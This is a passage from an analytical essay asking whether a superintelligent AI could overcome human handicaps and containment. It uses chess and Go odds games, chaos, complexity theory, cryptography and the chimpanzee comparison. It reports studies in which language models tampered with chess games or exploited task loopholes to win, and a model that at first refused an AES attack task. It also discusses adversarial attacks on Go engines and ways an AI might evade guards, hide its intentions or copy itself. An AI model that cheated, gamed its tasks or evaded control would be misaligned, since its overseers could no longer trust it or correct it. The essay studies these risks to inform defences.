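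The broadest argument is that skill should matter more in the physical world than in chess because there are vastly more possible actions. One commenter observed that skill stops mattering almost immediately in tic-tac-toe but matters much more in chess, and thought that humans act in the physical world like a four-year-old playing their third game of chess. A second commenter thought even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive there.

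TextCraft gives this some support. Nine of its models took a quiz on real positions from the game, and all of them answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. Yet in the tournament the best model won 96 of its 100 games and the worst won 4. All of them understood the positions, so the gap came from how they used that understanding. Both sides started level in those games, however, so the results don't show whether skill helps more against a handicap in a bigger game. A bigger game also leaves more to chance. A third commenter replied that in a very uncertain world, better thinking may help only on average over a long time, while a struggle for control of the world might happen once.

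### Moves outside the rules

A participant in a 2025 discussion of AI safety pointed out that Stockfish can't edit the board or rob its opponent. A superintelligence told to win at queen odds might cheat. Researchers had already seen a mild version of this in language models.

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, told seven language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. The models could reach the software that ran the game, and each could write out its reasoning before moving. The researchers counted how often a model tried to tamper with the game instead of playing on. Time reports that they ran hundreds of trials with each model.

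| Model | Tried to tamper without a hint | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 37% | 6% |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini | 0% | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0%, but tried after hints | – |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 0% | – |

In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, called the figures approximate because companies can change their models without telling anyone. The team left out higher rates from early tests of o1-preview after the rates dropped. R1 also had less time to reason because demand for it was heavy.

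A critic on LessWrong objected to Palisade's word "hacking". The researchers had given the models access to the files, encouraged them to look around and told them to win, without saying that the game was a fair test of chess. The critic argued that a programmer in that position might reasonably edit the game. A defender answered that the models know the rules of chess, and that most of them didn't edit the game. For the question of who would win a conflict, whether the tampering worked matters more than what it is called. Stockfish had no defence against tampering, because its search considers only legal moves, but the tampering worked in only 6% of o1-preview's trials, even though the model had access to the files.

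Later tests found similar behaviour, but the rates depended heavily on the instructions. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) described a nearly hopeless game of tic-tac-toe to three models and asked what they would do. Overall, o3-mini chose to tamper with the game 37.1% of the time, R1 27.5% and o1 17.5%. With a neutral instruction or none, no model exceeded 6%. When the models were told to find a creative way to win, the average rate was 77.3%. When told never to consider a losing move, each model quit at least half the time instead of playing on.

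Ladish thought training models to solve hard problems makes them "relentless". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers evidence for this. It tested models on eight tasks with loopholes, such as meeting a sales quota by recording an invalid sale. In four pairs of models, the one with more reasoning training exploited the loopholes 32% to 170% more often.

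In September 2026 Dean Valentine reported that two much newer models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable, still broke the rules in simple variants of tests from 2025. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated Valentine's chess test with one sentence changed. They asked the model to demonstrate its chess ability with other players instead of asking it to beat the best chess algorithms, and cheating fell sharply. In their own chess and Go games, models started from favourable positions but could get forbidden help from an engine. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to get this help, GPT-6 Astra tried in 25% of games, and Grok 4.7 tried in all of them. So some models try to break the rules even when they aren't losing.

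These tests measure how readily a model uses an opening that its testers left for it, not how well it could find one that people had tried to close. In TextCraft, where players could only submit orders, Artiles and colleagues audited the 270 games of the top three models and ran automatic checks on all 900 games. They found no rule violations and no win that relied on a software flaw. Moves outside the rules therefore help an AI only to the extent that people leave openings they don't know about, and Cegłowski's complaints about insecure webcams suggest that they leave many.

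### Differences said to favour humans

People can also set aside the rules, many of which they wrote. One commenter under titotal's post thought human institutions would be easy to topple, citing Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes. Another replied that Britain could have used tax and bank records to restore people's fortunes to their levels of a couple of years earlier, then issued notes that were harder to forge. A plan that depends on people following their own rules may fail once they see what is happening.

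Humans can also win a real conflict by shutting the AI down, whereas a chess player who unplugs Leela doesn't win the game. This advantage lasts only while they know they need it and can reach every machine the AI runs on, so an AI that could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere would remove much of the advantage.

An AI's developers choose the starting position. They decide what to connect the AI to and how much computing power it gets, so they can give it a handicap far larger than the loss of a queen. But they will find it hard to judge how large the handicap must be, since Leela soon outgrew handicaps that had looked safe. Developers who want useful work from the system also have a reason to keep the handicap small.

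People also don't have to play alone. A human who starts with an extra queen against Leela and secretly takes advice from Stockfish should win almost every time. Similarly, titotal suggests that people could defeat a superintelligence with the help of a less intelligent AI. Unlike a human, that AI could keep up with the superintelligence's speed.

AI systems that people rely on for protection may not stay loyal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to dragons that people enslave while they are young. However slowly the dragons grow, one day they will "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes this and replies that nobody can know whether slower growth would make dragons safer, because dragons don't exist. That is fair, but AI systems could still coordinate against people as the dragons do. Having several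 AI systems protects people only if the systems don't side with each other, and similarly trained systems may well fail in similar ways.

The AI may also get only one attempt. Leela's odds networks trained on huge numbers of games, while an AI that tried to take over the world would have no earlier takeovers to learn from and might not survive a failure.

An experiment in TextCraft shows how much practice can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote short handbooks for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished last in the tournament. Haiku lost every game against Claude Sonnet 5 when Sol had seen only the rules, but won half when Sol had also read Haiku's earlier games. The rules-only handbooks contained hedged advice, such as expanding "only when rich and secure", while those informed by the games had a definite plan of six to eight workers and an early barracks.

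Haiku practised against four simple scripted opponents on a single map, yet the lessons worked against a much better player. An AI might similarly rehearse parts of a takeover on easier targets, by persuading customers or probing computer networks, without rehearsing the whole. But Haiku never won against Claude Opus 5, which adapted to its opponent, so rehearsal may help little if people change their behaviour once the attempt begins. It's also unclear how much of this applies to a superintelligence. The researchers think weak models need a definite plan because they can't judge when to apply general advice, but a very strong player might manage with the rules alone.

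Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same point to people, who they think will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Barnett and colleagues disagree, because they expect AI systems to pass through a long period of intermediate power. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. People could observe and correct problems during that period, though AI systems would also get some practice at resisting control. Without such a period, both sides would enter the conflict without practice, which might favor the better thinker.

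### Mr. Humman and the master

Much of the argument that the AI would win depends on it finding moves that people haven't thought of. In the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), Yudkowsky tries to explain why people underrate players who are far above their own level.

Mr. Humman, a chess player in a small American town, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting international master, Mr. Assi. Tessa, a younger resident, points out that a 40% chance would require a rating of about 2330. Humman loses and blames bad luck, because the game had seemed undecided to him until he lost his last rook. Assi had been playing two other people and editing an essay during the game, and had chosen not to exploit most of Humman's mistakes so that the game would last long enough for Humman to learn something.

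Humman can see that Assi is faster, and admits it. But because Assi's moves involve no rule or idea that is new to him, he can't tell that they are better. He thinks that a truly superior player would need "some sort of miracle move". Later he tells Tessa that nothing could be more intelligent than a human, since humans already have language and abstract thought. She replies that arguments like his "prove too much", because they would also show that a human can't be smarter than a squirrel, and then two robots the size of mosquitoes kill them both.

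The story is right that a loser's impression of a game is poor evidence of how close it was. A rating is more reliable because it depends only on results.

But Humman and Assi start with equal armies, like Kasparov and Mr. G. If Assi had given up his queen and both rooks, 40% might have been a sensible estimate. The story shows that people may misjudge how large a gap in skill is, but the robots at the end assume that the gap is enough to overcome any disadvantage.

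Some readers also questioned how it treats skill. One imagined two chess bots that never make an objective mistake, meaning they never turn a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. The first sets traps, as Leela does, and beats every human. The second offers a draw whenever perfect play would lead to one and resigns whenever perfect play would lose, so its rating might never reach 1000. Two flawless players can therefore get very different results against imperfect opponents. This example and Stockfish's losses to titotal both suggest that a mind could be far above ours by one measure and still play badly from a weak position.

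Others complained that Humman was a straw man and that nobody important in the debate reasons as he does. Another reader disagreed, pointing to people at a leading AI company who expect humans to remain useful for one of the reasons Humman gives.

### An argument that could prove anything

Another commenter under the story described a colleague who planned to deal with a hostile AI by pulling the plug. The commenter answered that the AI would have arranged another power supply. When the colleague suggested a nuclear weapon, the commenter said the AI would be ready for that too, because a superintelligence "will have already figured out any plan you can come up with".

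Whether the reply about the power supply is right depends on where the AI runs and who guards the building. The last reply doesn't depend on any facts about the situation. It would apply equally to an AI running on a single laptop at the bottom of a mine, with an hour of battery left. It would also imply that a superintelligence could give checkmate with a lone king. Tessa's objection to Humman therefore applies here too, because the argument predicts victory from every position, even those that can't be won.

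Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's work "fundamentally untestable", though they mainly mean its claims about what AI systems will want. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a version of this objection that also applies to what AI systems will be able to do. The complaint is that whenever someone rules out one route to catastrophe, believers find another. One reply is that falsifiability doesn't work this way, and that evidence could count for or against a theory even if nobody could strictly refute it.

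I think the complaint is half right. We can test the forecast that Kasparov will beat Mr. G without naming Kasparov's moves. It is also fair to find a second plan after the first has failed, since a real opponent would do the same. But someone who won't accept that any starting position is too weak is defending the strong claim, which is false. Saying that a superintelligence would lose if it had no network connection and only a month before shutdown would give others a claim they can examine.

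### What a better experiment would look like

Many of the readers who disliked titotal's experiment wanted someone to repeat it in another game. One suggestion was Go, where a weaker player can start with extra stones. A commenter estimated that the engine KataGo, on ordinary hardware, could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game.

KataGo's main developer explained that the engine had trained only a little for such games. In some practice games, one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides knew it. Since the same network played both sides, the weaker side would soon learn to avoid any trick the stronger side discovered. The stronger side therefore had to learn general ways to exploit its advantage, such as steering towards positions where a shallow search goes wrong. This method would be a good way to train the stronger player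 in other games too, but Go, unlike a real conflict, still has turns and no hidden information.

Commenters also proposed StarCraft, a video game in which players gather resources and fight in real time while seeing only the parts of the map near their own forces. TextCraft is a similar text-based game that language models can play. Players give orders at the same time, most of the map starts out hidden, and a player can have an ally. GPT-6 Astra won a TextCraft tournament, but it opened nearly every game in much the same way. Three of its four losses were to Claude Fable 5.1, which had a good counter to that opening.

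The tournament used symmetrical maps, and each pair of models played every map from both ends, so the results measure skill without any handicap. A handicap looks easy to add, since users can create their own maps and rules, and a game costs between $0.23 and $6.93 per model. An experimenter could give the weaker player more and more workers until it won half its games. If it needed three times as many as its opponent, the break-even handicap for that pair would be three.

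The experimenter could then change one condition at a time. If the break-even handicap rose from three to ten when the map was hidden, that would be direct evidence that hidden information favours the better player, and it would measure by how much. Other runs could give the weaker side an ally, or allow the stronger side only one game with no practice. Some of the weaker players should be people, because Leela's results depended so much on the kinds of mistakes humans make.

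Even this would miss some differences. Response time has no effect in TextCraft, so the game can't test the value of speed unless someone adds a clock. It also can't show what happens when one side is unaware of the conflict, because both players know from the start that they have an enemy. To test that, the game would have to begin as a joint project between a well-supplied team and a more capable partner, with the team deciding how far to trust the partner without knowing whether it would gain by turning on them.

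## Where does more intelligence stop helping?

An experiment like that could find the handicap at which one player breaks even, but it couldn't show whether a much better player would overcome a larger one. Mathematics can sometimes answer that kind of question. It can show that a superintelligence would do no better than a careful person at some tasks, and that at others it would do better but still fail.

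### Positions that no skill can win

A child can learn tic-tac-toe by heart. Chess has far too many positions for that, but it has the same structure: two players take turns, both see the whole position, chance plays no part and play must eventually end. Zermelo's theorem, which goes back to a 1913 paper by Ernst Zermelo, applies to all such games. In every position, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

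The proof works backwards from the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. One move earlier, a position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and otherwise it is drawn. Repeating this step labels every position back to the start, and the labels don't depend on how clever the players are.

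A player in a lost position can therefore win only through the opponent's errors, as Leela does at queen odds. Skill still matters, because it can give the opponent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a human has a won position, needs n more moves to finish, and has a probability p of throwing the win away on each of them:

chance of keeping the win = (1 − p)^n

If a human has a 1% chance of throwing away a winning position on each move, and the win takes 70 moves, they keep it only 49% of the time. The engine can raise the chance of an error by setting traps, and prolong the game by avoiding trades. But if the win takes three moves, the same human succeeds 97% of the time, and the engine can do little to change that.

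Computers have used Zermelo's backward method to label every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. A beginner who could consult those tables wouldn't need to find the moves and would never spoil a won endgame they cover, even against an opponent far better than Stockfish. Somebody did the work in advance, as with the prison wall that lets a guard hold a more intelligent prisoner.

A real conflict doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because both sides hide information and act at the same time. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers finite contests like this if one side's gain is the other's loss. It shows that each side has a best plan, which may involve choosing at random, and that this plan guarantees at least a certain probability of winning rather than a definite result. For an AI on a sealed machine with an hour of power left, that probability may be close to zero.

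Any lost position, such as the lone king's, refutes the strong claim, but it is weaker evidence against the middle claim, which is about the disadvantages that a real system is likely to have. Even people who know they are in a conflict must find the winning plan and carry it out without a fatal mistake. Switching off one machine in one room takes one good decision, but supervising a system that millions of people use every day takes a very long run of them, and by the formula above, the chance of avoiding a fatal mistake falls as the run gets longer.

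### Forecasts that run out

Chaos theory explains why a real mind couldn't calculate the whole future, even if the laws of physics left nothing to chance. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could do so because it knew every force in nature and the position of every object. People who expect a superintelligence to foresee every countermeasure have something similar in mind.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every d days, then

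error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/d)

and a forecast lasts until the error reaches the largest size that anyone can tolerate:

length of forecast = d × log2(largest tolerable error / initial error)

The logarithm is bad news for the forecaster. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once they have grown to 32 times their original size. The forecast then lasts ten days, which is roughly when real ones stop doing better than historical averages for the time of year. More precise measurements help very little:

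| Precision of the measurements | Length of the forecast |
|---|---|
| As now | 10 days |
| 2 times better | 12 days |
| 32 times better | 20 days |
| 1,000 times better | 30 days |
| 1,000,000 times better | 50 days |

Thermal noise and quantum effects also limit how precisely anything can be measured, and chaos can amplify the resulting small errors until they determine what happens at the scale of people and storms. Beyond that point, more intelligence cannot recover the missing information.

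Chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, although nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies atomic noise into different decisions. If it does, a captive couldn't calculate today how a guard would respond to a particular sentence next month, and long, delicate schemes would tend to fail.

The usual reply is that one can steer a system without being able to predict it. An expert pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it within reach of the flippers and away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. Salespeople manage customers without a model of their neurons. Averages are also often predictable when details aren't, as with climate and weather, though in some chaotic systems even the averages drift. A program that did the work of a trillion clever people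 still couldn't predict whether it would rain in London three months from now, but it could plan for both possibilities.

The reply is right, but steering needs regular contact. If errors double every two days, someone who measures and corrects the system daily never faces an error more than about 1.4 times its original size. Someone who can act only once a month faces errors that have doubled 15 times, growing more than 32,000-fold. Similarly, a captive that talks to its guards all day can notice when a line of persuasion is failing and try another, but one that sends a single message a month has to guess what will work. Limiting how often a captive can communicate therefore reduces its ability to correct its mistakes, as well as the number of words a guard reads.

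Guards can also make themselves harder to predict by searching bags at random. If they roll dice to give each bag a one-in-ten chance of being searched, a planner who can't see or influence the dice can't use the guards' psychology to predict which bags the dice will pick. A scheme that needs 20 smuggled parts in 20 separate bags has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of avoiding every search. The guards at Clinton could have done this, but it would have worked only if they had searched the bags the dice picked.

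Chaos rules out some of the plans that superintelligences carry out in stories, particularly those that depend on a long chain of exact predictions. But it doesn't rule out a flexible plan by a system in constant contact with people, as commercial AI systems are.

### Problems too hard to compute

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, proposes a limit that sounds much firmer. It objects that people arguing about superintelligence assume the machine has godlike powers of calculation, then discuss only whether it could deceive people or seize the power grid. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, suggests that nothing has such powers.

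The essay's examples of hard problems include finding the shortest route through a list of cities and choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. These problems are NP-complete or closely related to problems that are. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method for finding one stays fast as the problem grows. Pebblebed wants people to use hard problems to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape", with cryptography as the model.

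A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. A more intelligent machine that tried keys one at a time would be no faster. If every dangerous command to a power station needed a signature that only a key-holder could produce, an AI without the key might be unable to issue those commands however well it reasoned.

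But the machine could look for a shortcut instead of trying keys one at a time, and for almost all the cryptography in use, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Pebblebed concedes that the central question, whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P versus NP), is still open. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that any particular cipher was secure. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, describes the mathematical assumptions behind it as shaky. People trust these assumptions mainly because clever people have attacked them for years and failed, which is evidence about human ability rather than a superintelligence's.

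### What AI found in 2026

That evidence soon looked weaker. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography. The model found a hidden symmetry in the underlying mathematics that earlier work had shown would help an attacker who could find it.

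The new method recovers a key for the smallest version of HAWK in 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, about 67 million times fewer. It still takes exponential time, so the larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key length would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

The same model made the best attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The attack works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling and requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. At first the model refused the task, on the grounds that AES was the most studied cipher of its kind and had no easy weaknesses left. The researchers had to prompt it repeatedly to look for something new.

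In October AI overturned the exponential time hypothesis, which much theoretical work had relied on. The hypothesis concerned satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Trying every choice for n variables takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis said that every method takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model discovered the method, and Anthropic published a computer-checkable proof.

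OpenAI had announced its own refutation of ETH a day earlier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out that OpenAI's algorithm saves no time on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, because it tries all the possibilities. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so no computer will ever hold a formula on which the algorithm helps. Theorists had been wrong about what was possible in principle, but the algorithm gave attackers no advantage.

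AI has also proved that some limits are real. In November, according to the Computational Complexity post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic released a computer-checked proof about the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. The determinant, which is the same sum with some of the signs changed, is easy to compute. The proof shows that if a calculation may use only addition and multiplication, the number of steps it needs for the permanent eventually exceeds every fixed power of the table's size. No amount of intelligence can remove that limit. But ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, so the proof doesn't settle P versus NP, which the post's author, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, thinks is still far out of reach "for man or machine".

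The most serious findings are also the least public. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics, not in anyone's code, and have always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods, based on different mathematics, that the US standards agency chose to withstand quantum computers.

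A separate result does concern the mathematics behind two of those standards. Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*, reports that an unreleased Claude model found a new way to attack the lattice problems on which they rest. The cryptographer Noah Stephens-Davidowitz told Shao that a real attack would need "something like a computer much larger than the observable universe", but he took the work seriously because it contained ideas that experts hadn't known about.

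### What is left of the box

These discoveries weaken the most important part of Pebblebed's proposal. A box built on an unproved assumption can hold an AI only if the AI can't find a shortcut the cryptographers missed, and a superintelligence is by definition better at finding shortcuts. The essay reported that serious people were mostly not worried about strong AI breaking cryptography, but by December 2026 the US National Security Agency was urging the operators of national security systems to replace their cryptography at once.

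They don't show that every box will break. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, denies that the foundations are crumbling and expects AI to help discover fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system. Shafi Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on those foundations and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who similarly thought that in the best case AI's attacks would leave people with real confidence in the hard problems that survived. But Green allowed that AI might undermine all of them, or that we might live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where secret-key encryption is possible but public-key encryption isn't.

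No amount of intelligence can break a one-time pad, a cipher in which two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once. The scrambled message is equally consistent with every possible message of that length, and Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper learns nothing from it except the length. The cipher's security relies on no unproved assumption, but the two people have to exchange the key safely and keep it secret, which is too cumbersome for most uses.

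Being able to switch cryptographic methods quickly also helps. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness should be judged by agility, not by faith in any single algorithm. But agility helps only people who learn of a weakness in time. Here the companies controlled the models that found the flaws and could warn the government, whereas a hostile AI that found one would keep quiet. Defenders are also slow to switch. The attack on HAWK took two and a half days, while Anthropic and OpenAI expect to be replacing their own systems into the first half of 2027, even after moving that work forward by years.

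Even if the cryptography held and an AI couldn't forge a signature, it could try to persuade, bribe or trick whoever has the key. It could also look for mistakes in the software. Before Claude found flaws in the algorithms themselves, it had found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and those errors let an attacker in without solving any hard problem.

Pebblebed also argues more generally that an AI faces hard problems everywhere, even if nobody builds a box to hold it, but this tells us even less about who would win. Complexity theory is mostly about exact answers to the worst cases, and a delivery company does fine with a route 1% longer than the best one. People also face the same hard problems. Nobody has solved chess, and possibly nobody ever will, yet Stockfish beats every human because it gets closer to perfect play than they do. In a conflict, a limit that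 applies to both sides helps the less intelligent side only if the more intelligent side has to get past that limit to win.

### Blind spots

A mind far above the human level on average may still be far below it at some tasks. The best evidence comes from Go. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go engine KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not otherwise play Go well.

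The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's own, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A moderately good human player can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo plays as if it were safe until it can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learnt the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help during play.

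KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from such games. In 2024 a follow-up study, led by Tom Tseng, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each of them:

| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

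Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but none stopped a new attacker that had practised against that defence. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, so knowing about the weakness was not enough to fix it.

Chess engines have a comparable weakness in fortresses, positions where the side with less material can't lose because its defence can't be broken. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives an example in which White has extra pieces that can't get through and Black need only move the king back and forth. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the draw that the rules allow after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and Leela Chess Zero does no better.

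A commenter explained that nobody had fixed this because Stockfish's developers test each change by having versions of the engine play each other, and fortresses come up too rarely in those games for detecting them to be worth the extra complexity. Someone could probably build a slightly weaker Stockfish that could detect fortresses. Training tends to leave blind spots like this in situations that ordinary opponents rarely create but an enemy has good reason to seek out.

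Even so, as another commenter put it, "Dominant doesn't mean perfect". A human who knows all about fortresses still has to survive long enough to build one, and then gets only a draw.

KataGo is a harder case for that argument. It too dominated everyone until somebody searched methodically for a way to beat it, and then an amateur could win almost every time. So an AI can have blind spots and still win, but its usual success doesn't show that those blind spots are harmless. The middle claim depends heavily on whether people would find a usable weakness before they needed it.

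The developers of a superintelligence would have one important advantage, which is that they could run copies of it and look for its weaknesses as often as they liked. Wang and colleagues' program learnt in a similar way, by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that couldn't change in response. But KataGo repeats its mistake in the next game because it doesn't learn between games, whereas a hostile superintelligence might fall for a trick only once. It could also practise against imitations of people, as Leela did in training, and people have blind spots that they can't train away.

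### What the guards can't check

The limits discussed so far apply to the AI, but a well-known theorem also limits what its guards can do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

They build on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. In rough outline, if such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The decider would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist.

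Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm-checker would do the impossible job:

1. Suppose a checker called Harm always gives a correct yes or no on whether a program will hurt anyone.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program hurts people if and only if T stops on I.
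5. Asking Harm about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops, for any T and I.
6. Turing proved that nothing can do that in general, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is correct, but the paper's title greatly overstates the result. The proof shows that no single procedure works for all programs, which doesn't mean there is a program that no procedure can judge. A checker that approves only programs with no instructions for acting on the outside world will be right about every program it approves. It will also reject many harmless programs, which the theorem allows.

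The paper defines containment as blocking a superintelligence whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. Without the second condition, a guard could contain the system by blocking everything. The theorem therefore rules out a guard that never lets harm through and never stops anything harmless. Ordinary prisons have never had such a guard either, though captors who want work from their prisoner would want one.

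A guard can also limit what a program is able to do without predicting what it will do. No general method can determine whether every program will eventually stop, but any program will stop if its computer's battery runs out in an hour. Walls and power switches work in the same way, so Turing's proof doesn't rule them out. Whether they would work against a superintelligence depends on physics, engineering and the people in charge.

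The busy beaver problem, which the paper discusses, illustrates the gap between general and particular cases. The problem is to find which program of a given size runs longest, or writes the most symbols, before it stops. No procedure can do this for every size. When the paper appeared, the best known program for one very simple kind of machine with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to prove that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the record couldn't be beaten, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

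Alfonseca and colleagues don't think this sort of success will extend to superintelligence. People can formally verify software for tasks such as scheduling trains, but a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs and take the state of the world as its input. This is a reasonable worry about practical difficulty, not impossibility. They accept that approximate methods might leave only a tiny risk of error. They also note that people already run billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

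The reduction doesn't depend on the captive's intelligence. The harmful program in step 3 can be a few lines long and unintelligent, so the theorem applies as much to phone apps as to superintelligences. It also means that an AI can't have a general method for deciding whether an arbitrary guard program will ever let it out. The AI would have to study its particular guard, just as its guards would have to study that particular AI.

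## Has intelligence brought power among humans?

Mathematics can show that extra intelligence sometimes makes no difference, but not how much power intelligence usually brings, so both sides turn to history. People who expect a superintelligence to win point to what humans have done to other animals, while doubters reply that the cleverest humans are seldom in charge.

### Humans and chimpanzees

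Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people will decide whether chimpanzees survive. The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the usual explanation, that humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and then questions it. A superintelligence would supposedly be to us what we are to chimpanzees. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) says the human population grew from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to over eight billion today, and notes that people usually credit such achievements to general intelligence.

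Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants and gnats in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), crows and their relatives seem to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, and they don't control other species either. A defender can answer that controlling other species takes a level of intelligence that only humans have reached. That fits the facts, but then the comparison is evidence only about the effect of reaching that level, not of going far beyond it.

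The former AI researcher David Chapman objects that humans became powerful too late for intelligence to be the explanation. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that greatly increased their power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. The comparison with chimpanzees is exaggerated, since people had settled Australia and the Americas long before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But the timing is a problem for the simple version of the argument. Growth from 300,000 people to eight billion is about 15 doublings, and the latest doubling took less than 50 years, during which human brains hardly changed.

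Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) adds that chimpanzees beat people at some working memory tests and some maze video games. Humans stand apart because they learn language, learn from each other and cooperate, which lets each generation build on the last. Carlsmith thinks a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Vinding describes the moves from no language to language, and from no cumulative technology to some, as steps from zero to one. An AI could extend what people have built, but it couldn't repeat those steps.

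Culture itself depends on intelligence. A chimpanzee raised in a human household hears language every day but doesn't learn to read. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and something about them lets people absorb and improve what others know. Intelligence therefore helps explain why humans could accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees couldn't. That accumulated knowledge explains why people today can do so much more than equally intelligent people could 70,000 years ago.

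If culture is the source of human power, an AI starts ahead of early humans because it can read most of what people have written. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems would learn more from this writing than people do and coordinate better. But people learn from customs and objects as well as texts. A factory's owner can benefit from its builders' knowledge without having any of it, but an AI that had only read about factories could not.

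Vinding also argues that people could understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand people, because physics, economics and game theory apply to every possible mind. That is true, but such understanding may not help people much in a fight. Stockfish, for example, beats programmers who know exactly how it chooses its moves.

The comparison with chimpanzees is weakest on the timing that premise 5 requires. Humans took tens of thousands of years to gain their present power, and chimpanzees didn't know they needed to stop them. Even an AI that thought as fast as Vinge's captive would have to wait for crops to grow and mines to produce ore. Carlsmith gives more weight to the fact that people can control much of how they build an AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

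### Do the cleverest people rule?

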